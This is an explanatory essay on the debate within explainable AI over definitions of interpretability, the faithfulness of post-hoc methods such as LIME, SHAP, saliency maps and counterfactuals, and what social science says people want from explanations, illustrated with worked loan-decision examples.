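# The dispute within explainable AI over definitions, rigor and post-hoc explanation

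## Black-box models, interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that studies how people can understand the outputs of machine-learning systems. Much of its work concerns systems that sort or score cases, for example by whether a scan shows a tumour, whether the police will rearrest a released prisoner, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Since 2016, researchers have published many methods for explaining such outputs. Some of their colleagues object that researchers never agreed on what "interpretable" means, seldom checked whether their explanations were true of the systems they described, and too readily trusted explanations that a second program produces afterwards.

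A loan decision is enough to introduce the technical ideas on which the dispute turns.

### A loan model as the example

Suppose a bank holds records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower, called features, such as income, debts and missed payments, along with whether the borrower repaid. A training program adjusts the numbers in a formula until its outputs closely match the recorded outcomes, without anyone writing down what counts as a good reason to lend. The resulting function, called a trained classifier or model, turns a new applicant's features into a score, which the bank compares with a cut-off to decide whether to lend.

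Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two senses in which such a model can be a black box. First, the formula may be too complicated for any person to follow, even if the model is small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student, and it had 941 adjustable weights. Second, the formula may be a trade secret, so the applicant cannot inspect it even if it is simple.

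Designers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. The bank, for example, could use a short list of rules: refuse anyone with two or more missed payments in the past year, approve anyone else who earns more than £40,000, and refuse the rest. FICO, the American credit-score company, uses another restricted form, logistic regression, for its credit models. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using it, as Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

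A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour, produced by a separate method that leaves the black box unchanged. Lipton distinguishes this from transparency about how the model works. Unlike the rule list, which is its own explanation, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so somebody has to check whether the two match. Post-hoc explanations of single predictions are nonetheless the most prominent kind today, according to Günther, Szabados and colleagues in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026).

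### Saliency maps and LIME

Many post-hoc methods are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For images, the features are pixels, and the numbers are usually displayed as a heat map called a saliency map. Suppose the bank also uses a neural network to score a photograph of the applicant's payslip as genuine or forged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the basic method. For each pixel, the method computes the derivative of the network's score for "genuine", which is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. The method then drops their plus and minus signs, keeps the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and draws larger values brighter.

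The reasoning behind the recipe starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to one particular image, and the derivatives are the weights of that approximation. So the map shows only how tiny changes to the pixels would affect the score. If a loan model approves everyone with an income above £40,000, the derivative with respect to income is zero for an applicant on £60,000, even though income decided the case.

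Raw maps of this kind also tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A common alternative, Grad-CAM, starts from the grids of numbers that one of the network's last layers computes. It averages the derivatives over each grid to get a weight for that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarser but tends to carry more information about the class in question.

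Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, as a way to explain any classifier. It needs no derivatives and no access to the model's insides. LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that it can switch on or off, such as words in a text, patches of an image or entries on a loan form. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs the black box on each copy, and records the score. Copies closer to the original get more weight, by the rule exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The explanation consists of the coefficients of a linear model *g*, which LIME fits to the black box's scores *f* by keeping the weighted sum of (*f* − *g*)² small while using no more than a fixed number of parts.

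LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also state the method's main limit, which is that if the black box is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully there.

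### SHAP, with a worked case

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their rule for attribution from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP divides a prediction among the features in the same way. It starts from the average score over all applicants, then reveals one applicant's features one at a time and credits each feature with the change in the expected score when it appears. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order:

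$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature *i*, *N* is the set of all *M* features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a loan score is 1 when an applicant has both a sufficient income and a clean payment record, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the other, so a quarter have both and the average score is 1/4. For an applicant who has both, revealing the income first raises the expected score from 1/4 to 1/2, because half of applicants with a sufficient income also have a clean record. Revealing the record next raises it from 1/2 to 1. Income is therefore credited with 1/4 and the record with 1/2. In the opposite order,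 the two amounts are swapped. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8. Together they make 3/4, which is the applicant's score of 1 minus the average of 1/4. For an applicant with a sufficient income and a bad record, who scores 0, the same calculation gives +1/8 for income and −3/8 for the record, a total of −1/4.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used a medical version of this case in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Their risk score averages 20 over all patients and is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, so SHAP attributes 30 points of the 60-point difference to each symptom. When they asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points, the equal split was the most common answer.

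LIME gives different numbers for the same loan rule. If all four combinations of the two features are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives each feature 1/2 with a constant of −1/4, so it predicts 3/4 for an applicant whose actual score is 1. Lundberg and Lee emphasized this kind of gap. They proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have three properties together: the credits sum exactly to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent feature gets no credit (missingness), and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it more (consistency).

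*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to define *v*, that is, what to assume about the features not yet revealed. The choice can matter a good deal. For example, suppose a model uses only income, in a town where half the people have high incomes and exactly those people live in the north. If SHAP fills in an unknown income from what the postcode suggests, it gives income and postcode 1/4 each for a northern applicant. If it fills in the income from the whole town regardless of postcode, income gets 1/2 and postcode gets 0. Both results are Shapley values, but the first gives credit to postcode, which the model never uses.

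### Surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME imitates the black box around one applicant, but a surrogate model can also imitate it on all inputs. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which is to train the black box on the true outcomes and then train a decision tree on the black box's predictions. The black box still makes the decisions, and the tree supplies the explanations. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN program built such trees in 1996, before deep learning. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. It makes sense to measure fidelity on cases not used to fit the tree, as *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) does.

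A counterfactual explanation describes no part of the model at all. It is a statement of what change to the input would have changed the decision. In the example that Wachter and colleagues give, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program holds the model fixed and varies the applicant, looking for the altered applicant *x*′ that makes

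λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a score that misses the wanted score *y*′, the second penalises distance from the real applicant *x*, and the program raises λ until the score is close enough.

Which counterfactual counts as nearest depends on how the distance *d* is measured. Suppose an applicant could get the loan either by earning £15,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. In pounds, the debt change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how widely that feature typically varies, measured as the median distance from the median. If that figure is £10,000 for incomes and £2,000 for debts, the income change counts as 1.5 and the debt change as 2, so the income change is now the smaller one. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

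In their law-school experiment, the data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the first search returned counterfactuals with impossible race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers restricted the value to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network's score depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the score was independent of race.

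### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

All five methods produce an explanation that a loan officer can read out, but it may not be true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers confused faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct. Fidelity, as described above, measures how closely two models' outputs match and does not directly measure how either model arrives at them.

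A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose the bank's model uses only an applicant's postcode, and approves anyone whose postcode is on a list of twelve. It approves 50 of 100 applicants. Richer people live in those postcodes, so an income cut-off of £40,000 would give the same decision for 95 of the 100. The three most common postcodes on the list account for 20 of the approvals.

| Explanation offered | Fidelity | Faithful? | Plausible? |
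|---|---|---|---|
| "Approves incomes above £40,000" | 95% | No: the model never reads income | Yes |
| "Approves postcodes on the list of twelve" | 100% | Yes | Hardly: few would expect a bank to lend this way |
| "Approves the three most common postcodes on the list" | 70% | In part: right feature, incomplete rule | Hardly |
| "This applicant has sound finances and good prospects" | None to measure: it gives no rule for other cases | No | Yes |

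Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. These models typically use age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A surrogate could closely match such a model's predictions with a rule based on race, and a judge who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the model itself uses race.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot show whether the explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning, because people who do not know what the model computed can only judge plausibility. Better decisions by people who see the explanations do not show this either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to accept, though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.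 They also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful, since anything simpler than the model leaves something out, and they would prefer that researchers measure faithfulness by degree.

### Where the demand and the criticism came from

Demand for explanations rose quickly from 2016, when the best-performing models were often the hardest to understand. That year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, issued a call for work on explainable AI. The program began in May 2017 and was to last four years, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, attribute the program to the opacity of deep learning and similar methods. New law also added to the demand. In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation,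 which was due to take effect in 2018 with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, read the regulation as entitling people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues rejected that reading the next year.

Criticism came almost as quickly. Lipton presented his paper at a workshop in 2016, the year LIME appeared. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed ways to evaluate interpretability, including asking people to predict a model's output from its explanation. Tim Miller posted a long review of social science research on explanation the same year, and a journal published it in 2019. Rudin's attack on post-hoc explanation began as a 2018 workshop paper whose title opened with "Please Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning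 Models" and was published in a journal in 2019. Also in 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged many researchers' practice of treating attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model, as explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner could deliberately fool LIME and SHAP.

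## The argument that interpretability had no agreed meaning or test

In 2016, researchers regularly claimed that their models were interpretable, but few defined the term. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific" character. He compared researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability with the model properties they thought provided it. Both varied widely and sometimes conflicted, so he concluded that the term was ill-defined. He revised his paper in 2017, and a magazine for computing professionals published it in 2018.

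### Five aims behind one word

Lipton thought the demand for interpretability was meaningful. The usual score for a model needs only its predictions and the true outcomes, so a bank can work out how often its loan model is right without understanding the model. If the bank or its customers still want an interpretation, they must care about something the score leaves out. Lipton found five such concerns in the literature.

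Many researchers gave trust as a reason for wanting interpretability. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, then high enough accuracy justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. Whether to hand over control depends on which cases the model gets wrong, because a model that errs only where people also err would do no worse than they do.

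Other researchers hoped to learn about causes, although training only picks up associations. Others worried about transferability, meaning whether a model keeps working when circumstances change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The records showed this pattern, presumably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. Credit scores have a related weakness, since borrowers can improve theirs by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more.

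The fourth aim was informativeness, or giving a human decision-maker something more useful than a bare answer, such as a few similar past cases. The fifth was fair and ethical decisions. Lipton noted that the new European rules also called for decisions that people could contest. An explanation would help with that only if people could show its claims to be false, and if doing so changed the decision. He found almost nothing about this in the published work on interpretability.

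A method can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. For example, a list of similar borrowers may help a loan officer without indicating whether the model discriminates.

### Three kinds of transparency, and why linear models have no monopoly on them

The proposed solutions were just as mixed. Transparency alone came in three kinds.

Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It can be judged for the whole model or for a single prediction. A decision tree with 20 levels can have more than a million end points, too many to take in, but any one applicant passes through only 20 tests. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training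 procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a single solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton remarked that human beings have none of these three properties.

These distinctions undo a claim that was then common, that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had already questioned it for the large linear models that companies really use. Applied to some possible loan models, Lipton's categories give a patchwork:

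| Loan model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 plain features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 10,000 plain features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 5 features that engineers computed from dozens of others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neural network with a few hundred weights, plain features | With patience | Inputs yes, weights no | No |

Linear models have a clear advantage only in the last column. Lipton also pointed out that the linear models that compete with neural networks on accuracy are often large or heavily engineered. In earlier work on medical records, he and his colleagues had got linear models to perform nearly as well as a neural network, but only by using features that no longer had a plain meaning.

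Even the "yes" for decomposability in the top row needs some care, because a coefficient can look intuitive and still mislead. Lipton's example is the link between flu vaccination and the risk of flu, which can be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinic follows 1,000 old people, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the old, 20% of the vaccinated and 25% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 5% and 10%. A linear model that includes age gives vaccination a coefficient of −5 percentage points, the difference within each age group. If the clinic leaves age out, it finds 170 cases among the 1,000 vaccinated people and 130 among the 1,000 unvaccinated, so the coefficient becomes +4 points. Both models are small enough to check by hand, but a reader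 who took the second as a description of what vaccines do would wrongly conclude that they raise the risk of flu.

### Explanations without a standard of correctness

Lipton sorted post-hoc explanations into four kinds: text, visualizations of what a network has learned, local explanations such as saliency maps and LIME, and explanation by example, which reports the past cases the model treats as most similar to the current one. He noted in their favor that they don't affect the model's accuracy and are the only sort of explanation people can give of their own decisions.

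Lipton complained that nobody had settled what would make a post-hoc explanation correct. In one system he describes, a first model chose moves in a game and a second model learned to produce the kind of commentary human players gave. The commentary could be plausible without accurately reflecting how the first model chose its moves. Lipton also asked why people mostly used LIME on models whose derivatives they could have computed directly, and who was to say which settings were right.

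This gap is dangerous when developers choose explanations by asking people which they prefer. That method favors persuasive explanations, so developers may end up with misleading ones without intending to deceive anyone. Lipton compared this with college admissions, where officers credited applicants with "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton also warned advocates of transparent models that doctors might trust such a model sooner, but patients would get worse care if it were less accurate. To reduce the confusion over terms, he proposed that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition. Anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show evidence of meeting it, though he did not say what that evidence should look like.

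### Doshi-Velez and Kim on when explanation is needed

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two ways researchers supported claims of interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, and then competed to build the most accurate model in that class. Both approaches relied on the standard "you'll know it when you see it". This standard gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that relies on a few typical cases, though it is a reasonable place to start because people are the right judges of what they understand.

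Doshi-Velez and Kim began by asking when an explanation is needed. Machines that sort mail by postal code and aircraft collision-avoidance systems work without one, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long testing has given people reason to trust the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations are needed when the problem is incompletely stated, which they distinguished from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and account for it. A bank that wants a "fair" loan model can forbid the use of race, but it cannot list every form of unfairness in advance, so it has no complete goal to optimize or test against. More data would reduce the error in the missile estimate, but it would not supply the missing part of the bank's goal.

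They found the same incompleteness elsewhere. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A medical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the pills. In such cases, an explanation can help a person notice what the formal goal left out. This idea is close to Lipton's mismatch between the score and real life, but it is also useful for identifying when interpretability is unnecessary.

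### Three levels of evaluation, applied to one loan case

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic their task is. One application they suggest is helping a lawyer find discrimination in lending. Suppose a bank has two rule lists that describe its loan decisions equally well. The short list has four lines, one of which uses a "stability index" that engineers computed from a dozen other facts. The long list has nine lines, all in plain terms such as income, postcode and missed payments.

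Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. Lawyers who specialise in lending would review actual refusals, some using the short list and some the long one, and researchers would count the discriminatory refusals each group found. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how well the lawyers do with explanations written by a human expert. This method gives the strongest evidence, but it is expensive because the lawyers must be paid and somebody has to establish which refusals were discriminatory.

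Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. The researchers could recruit members of the public, show them an applicant and one of the lists, and ask what the model would decide (forward simulation). They could also ask what the applicant would need to change to get a different decision (counterfactual simulation), or which of the two lists is better (binary forced choice).

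These tests are cheaper, and some are more useful than others. Forced choice measures preference, which Lipton had warned against optimizing. Forward simulation is stricter, but a false explanation can still pass it. In the earlier example of a model that used only postcodes, people who believed it approved applicants with incomes above £40,000 would have predicted 95 of 100 decisions correctly. To catch the error, the researchers would have to include unusual cases, such as rich applicants from poor districts.

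Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers choose a formal property as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation and measure that. If the property is the number of lines, a four-line list scores better than a nine-line list.

The loan case also shows why a proxy of this kind needs earlier experiments with people. Counting lines works only if shorter lists are easier to understand, and that could well be false here, because few people would know what the stability index means. The public might predict the model's decisions better with nine plain lines. The lawyers might do better still, since the long list mentions postcodes, which would lead them to ask about race. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and note that the kind of chunk may matter as much as the number. They also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat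 larger model that confirms what they already know to a smaller, more opaque one. If experiments had shown that people do better with shorter lists as long as every line is in plain terms, researchers could then compare plain-language lists by length without recruiting anyone.

For the long term, they imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the result of an application-grounded test in each cell. Statistical analysis of the table might show which tasks have similar needs, such as those where the user has only seconds to decide. They admitted that filling it would be expensive. In the meantime, they asked researchers to match their evaluations to their claims. A paper that promises to help doctors should test its method with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

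Their own definition of interpretability, the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", leaves open what counts as "understandable". The experiments were meant to determine that for each task.

### Whether the concept is needed at all

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argued that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. It also rejected attempts to formalize them, because without an adequate account of the concept nobody can tell whether a technical property captures it. In Krishnan's view, people who complain that an algorithm is a black box usually want something further, such as justification or non-discrimination, and interpretability is only one possible means to it. She argued that researchers overlook other solutions by treating a lack of interpretability as the problem itself.

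A bank worried about discrimination, for example, could test its model without interpreting it, by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in details linked to race and comparing the outputs.

Krishnan also doubted that describing how a model works would give people what they ask for. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked to justify an answer and describes how their neurons fired, which may be true but doesn't justify the answer.

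Doshi-Velez and Kim had in effect already answered the first argument. Their case for explanation rests on biases that nobody thought of, whereas paired applications reveal discrimination only in the respects that the bank thought to vary. This answer seems right, but it supports interpretability only if explanations reveal unsuspected biases in practice, which has to be tested by experiment. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Even Lipton suggested that better performance measures could meet some of the demands that people were expressing as a wish for interpretability.

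### Attempts at a definition

Rudin instead held that interpretability is specific to a domain, so no all-purpose definition can exist. In lending, a useful constraint might be that a higher income never lowers the score. In radiology, it might be that the model compares a scan with known cases. This view satisfies Lipton's request for a stated definition if researchers state one each time, and Rudin could build her wider case for interpretable models on it. However, it means researchers can no longer say that one method is generally more interpretable than another.

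In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) defined the term more broadly, as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They set out three standards for judging the result. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. For example, a doctor with one patient and an engineer checking an image classifier for racial bias need different things from a model.

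Separating the two kinds of accuracy is useful because it shows two places where an interpretation can go wrong. If the loan model has learned a pattern that does not hold among borrowers, even a perfect description of the model gives false beliefs about them, and so does a poor description of a good model. Constraining a model's form tends to raise descriptive accuracy, sometimes at the expense of predictive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues also required stability, meaning that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change when the training data change slightly.

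However, their definition did not bring agreement. They wanted knowledge about the world through the model, whereas Rudin used "explanation" to mean an understanding of how the model works, not how the world works. Relevancy also depends on "insight", which is no easier to measure than "understandable".

A stricter proposal came from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, who called research on interpretable models ill-posed for want of an agreed definition. They count a model *m* as interpretable to a user if

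*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*,

where *τ* translates the model's numbers into the user's terms and *h* is the user's own reasoning. Suppose the model receives (0, 1) and returns 1. The user reads the same input as "no missed payments, sufficient income", works out "approve", and finds that the model's 1 also translates as "approve". If the two routes agree for every possible applicant, the model is fully interpretable to that user. If they agree for some applicants, it is partly so.

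This is close to Lipton's simulatability and amounts to a forward-simulation test covering every case, so it would expose the false belief about incomes above £40,000. But checking every case directly is impossible. Even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues show that checking becomes feasible if a small set of concepts carries all the information that matters for the task and translates soundly into the user's terms, though finding such concepts for a large model is most of the work.

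They were arguing partly against the textbook author Kevin Murphy, who claimed in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) answers the same claim by deriving the properties people discuss from a few formal principles. Neither proposal has ended the disagreement.

### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

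Ten years after Lipton's workshop paper, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, still found no agreement on basic terms, whom explainable AI is for, or how to measure its success. They included a glossary for their own use but did not claim that others would accept it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, made the complaint more specific in *Position* (2026). They argue that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation, no standard definition of particular types such as feature attributions, and no account of what the adjustable settings of its methods mean. Their example of such a setting is the size of LIME's neighbourhood, about which Lipton had raised much the same point. Only 11% of the recent conference papers they surveyed defined their objective formally. They do credit counterfactual explanations with a clear goal that a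 critic can check. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim nine years earlier, they propose treating each unvalidated automatic measure as a hypothesis about what helps people with a given task, and testing it.

Much of the criticism now concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network through its internal parts and computations. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label the entries with concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has defined "concept" or said how the chosen degree of sparsity affects what the result explains. Their objection is mainly to methods that promise to help users, and they exempt research that only seeks scientific understanding of networks.

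Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a model's insides be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example of the difficulty is a translation program that renders "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a unit in the network that becomes active for doctors is also active for men, and the data cannot show which label is right. The program is biased if the unit tracks the profession, but the unit's activity is no evidence of bias if it tracks the stated gender. Testing which it tracks requires cases that separate the two, such as a female doctor. Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, and found none that met all three standards. The grades are their own judgements, but they cite concrete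 failures, such as a study in which a feature for refusing requests, found in text formatted as chat, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A more direct check is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses using a standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity on 300 sentences from film reviews to tell positive from negative better than chance. This would normally be taken as evidence that the network represents sentiment, but random weights probably just preserve some trace of which words occurred. The paper recommends comparing every finding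 with the same analysis of a randomized network, though it concedes that this is a minimal requirement, and several incompatible explanations may still fit a trained network's behaviour equally well.

Other critics ask for clearer questions and concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a question such as "Is this the honesty feature?" doesn't specify what quantity the researcher is trying to estimate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues want philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts.

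Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are closer to Krishnan, whom they cite. They argue that the field lacks criteria for success more than it lacks methods, and that it should judge findings by the decisions they make possible, such as a repair to a model that developers would not otherwise have tried. The repair, they say, should also beat simpler alternatives such as rewording the prompt. They still accept exploratory work that has no use yet.

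Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanation research lacks the signal that guided deep learning, where rising accuracy on shared tests showed which ideas worked. They therefore reject the reply some researchers would make, that explanation methods might advance as deep learning did, by trial and error with theory far behind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's scope and standards as "still evolving" and proposes a common evaluation framework with five dimensions.

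## What social science says people want from an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments to settle what people find understandable. Psychologists and philosophers had studied for decades how people explain things to one another, but few AI researchers had read their work. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from that research and complained that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

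Miller had put the complaint more bluntly in *Explainable AI* (2017), written with Howe and Sonenberg, two colleagues at the University of Melbourne. They borrowed a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves and said that the inmates were running the asylum. They argued that AI researchers were doing the same with explanations, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who does not. In support, they quickly scanned one workshop's reading list and found that few of the papers cited any social science on explanation. They made some allowance for Ribeiro and colleagues, who had cited none but had run their own experiments with people, and they did not expect every paper to include such experiments.

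### Why this rather than that

The finding Miller considered most important is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) called what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This is often easier than giving a full explanation, because the explainer can leave out anything the two cases share.

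An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports this. They asked some people to describe a set of robots and others to explain why each robot belonged to its category. The people describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining focused on the features that distinguished the categories.

For example, the explanation for a loan refusal depends on the foil. Suppose a bank gives one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts five for every missed payment in the past year, and lends to anyone with at least 35 points. Anna earns £40,000 and has missed two payments, so she has 30 points and the bank refuses her.

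Last year Anna earned the same but had missed no payments, so she scored 40 points and got a loan. If she asks why the bank refused her this year after approving her last year, the answer is her two missed payments. Her neighbour Ben has also missed two payments, but he earns £50,000, so he scored 40 points and got his loan. If she asks why the bank approved Ben and not her, the answer is that he earns £10,000 more. Neither answer works for the other question, because Anna's income has not changed since last year and her payment record is no worse than Ben's.

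SHAP compares Anna with the average applicant, so it answers neither question. If the average applicant earns £38,000 and has missed one payment, SHAP assigns +2 points to her income and −5 to her payment record. The arithmetic is right, but if Anna was comparing herself with Ben, she would wrongly conclude that her income was not the problem.

People often leave the foil unstated, so a program has to ask for it or guess. Miller suggests assuming that they have the normal case in mind. A system that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with typical people who do not have it. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber do not accept that there is always a foil. They think that people who are merely curious may want the whole causal story, and that contrasts matter mainly when something surprises them.

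### A few causes out of many

People also expect an explainer to select which causes to mention. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route to enjoy the view, and in another he had taken his usual route but left early. The participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to wish away the unusual route or the early departure, whichever they had read about. When people took the perspective of the teenager's family instead, they more often wished the teenager had acted differently.

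The psychologist Denis Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in this story of a few paragraphs. People picked one or two causes, and their choice depended on what was unusual and whose side they were on. By the same reasoning, a loan officer and an applicant might want different causes cited for the same model's decision.

However, an explanation can leave out too much. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Participants understood the recommender best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. Since this experiment used a real machine-learning system, it deserves at least as much weight here as the story of Mr Jones.

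### Causes, statistics and simplicity

Miller summarised his third finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", though he added that truth and likelihood do. He argued that people want causes and find statistical generalisations unsatisfying by themselves. If a student asks why she got 50% in an exam, telling her that most of the class got the same mark hardly helps. She wants to know what she got wrong, or at least why the class did badly.

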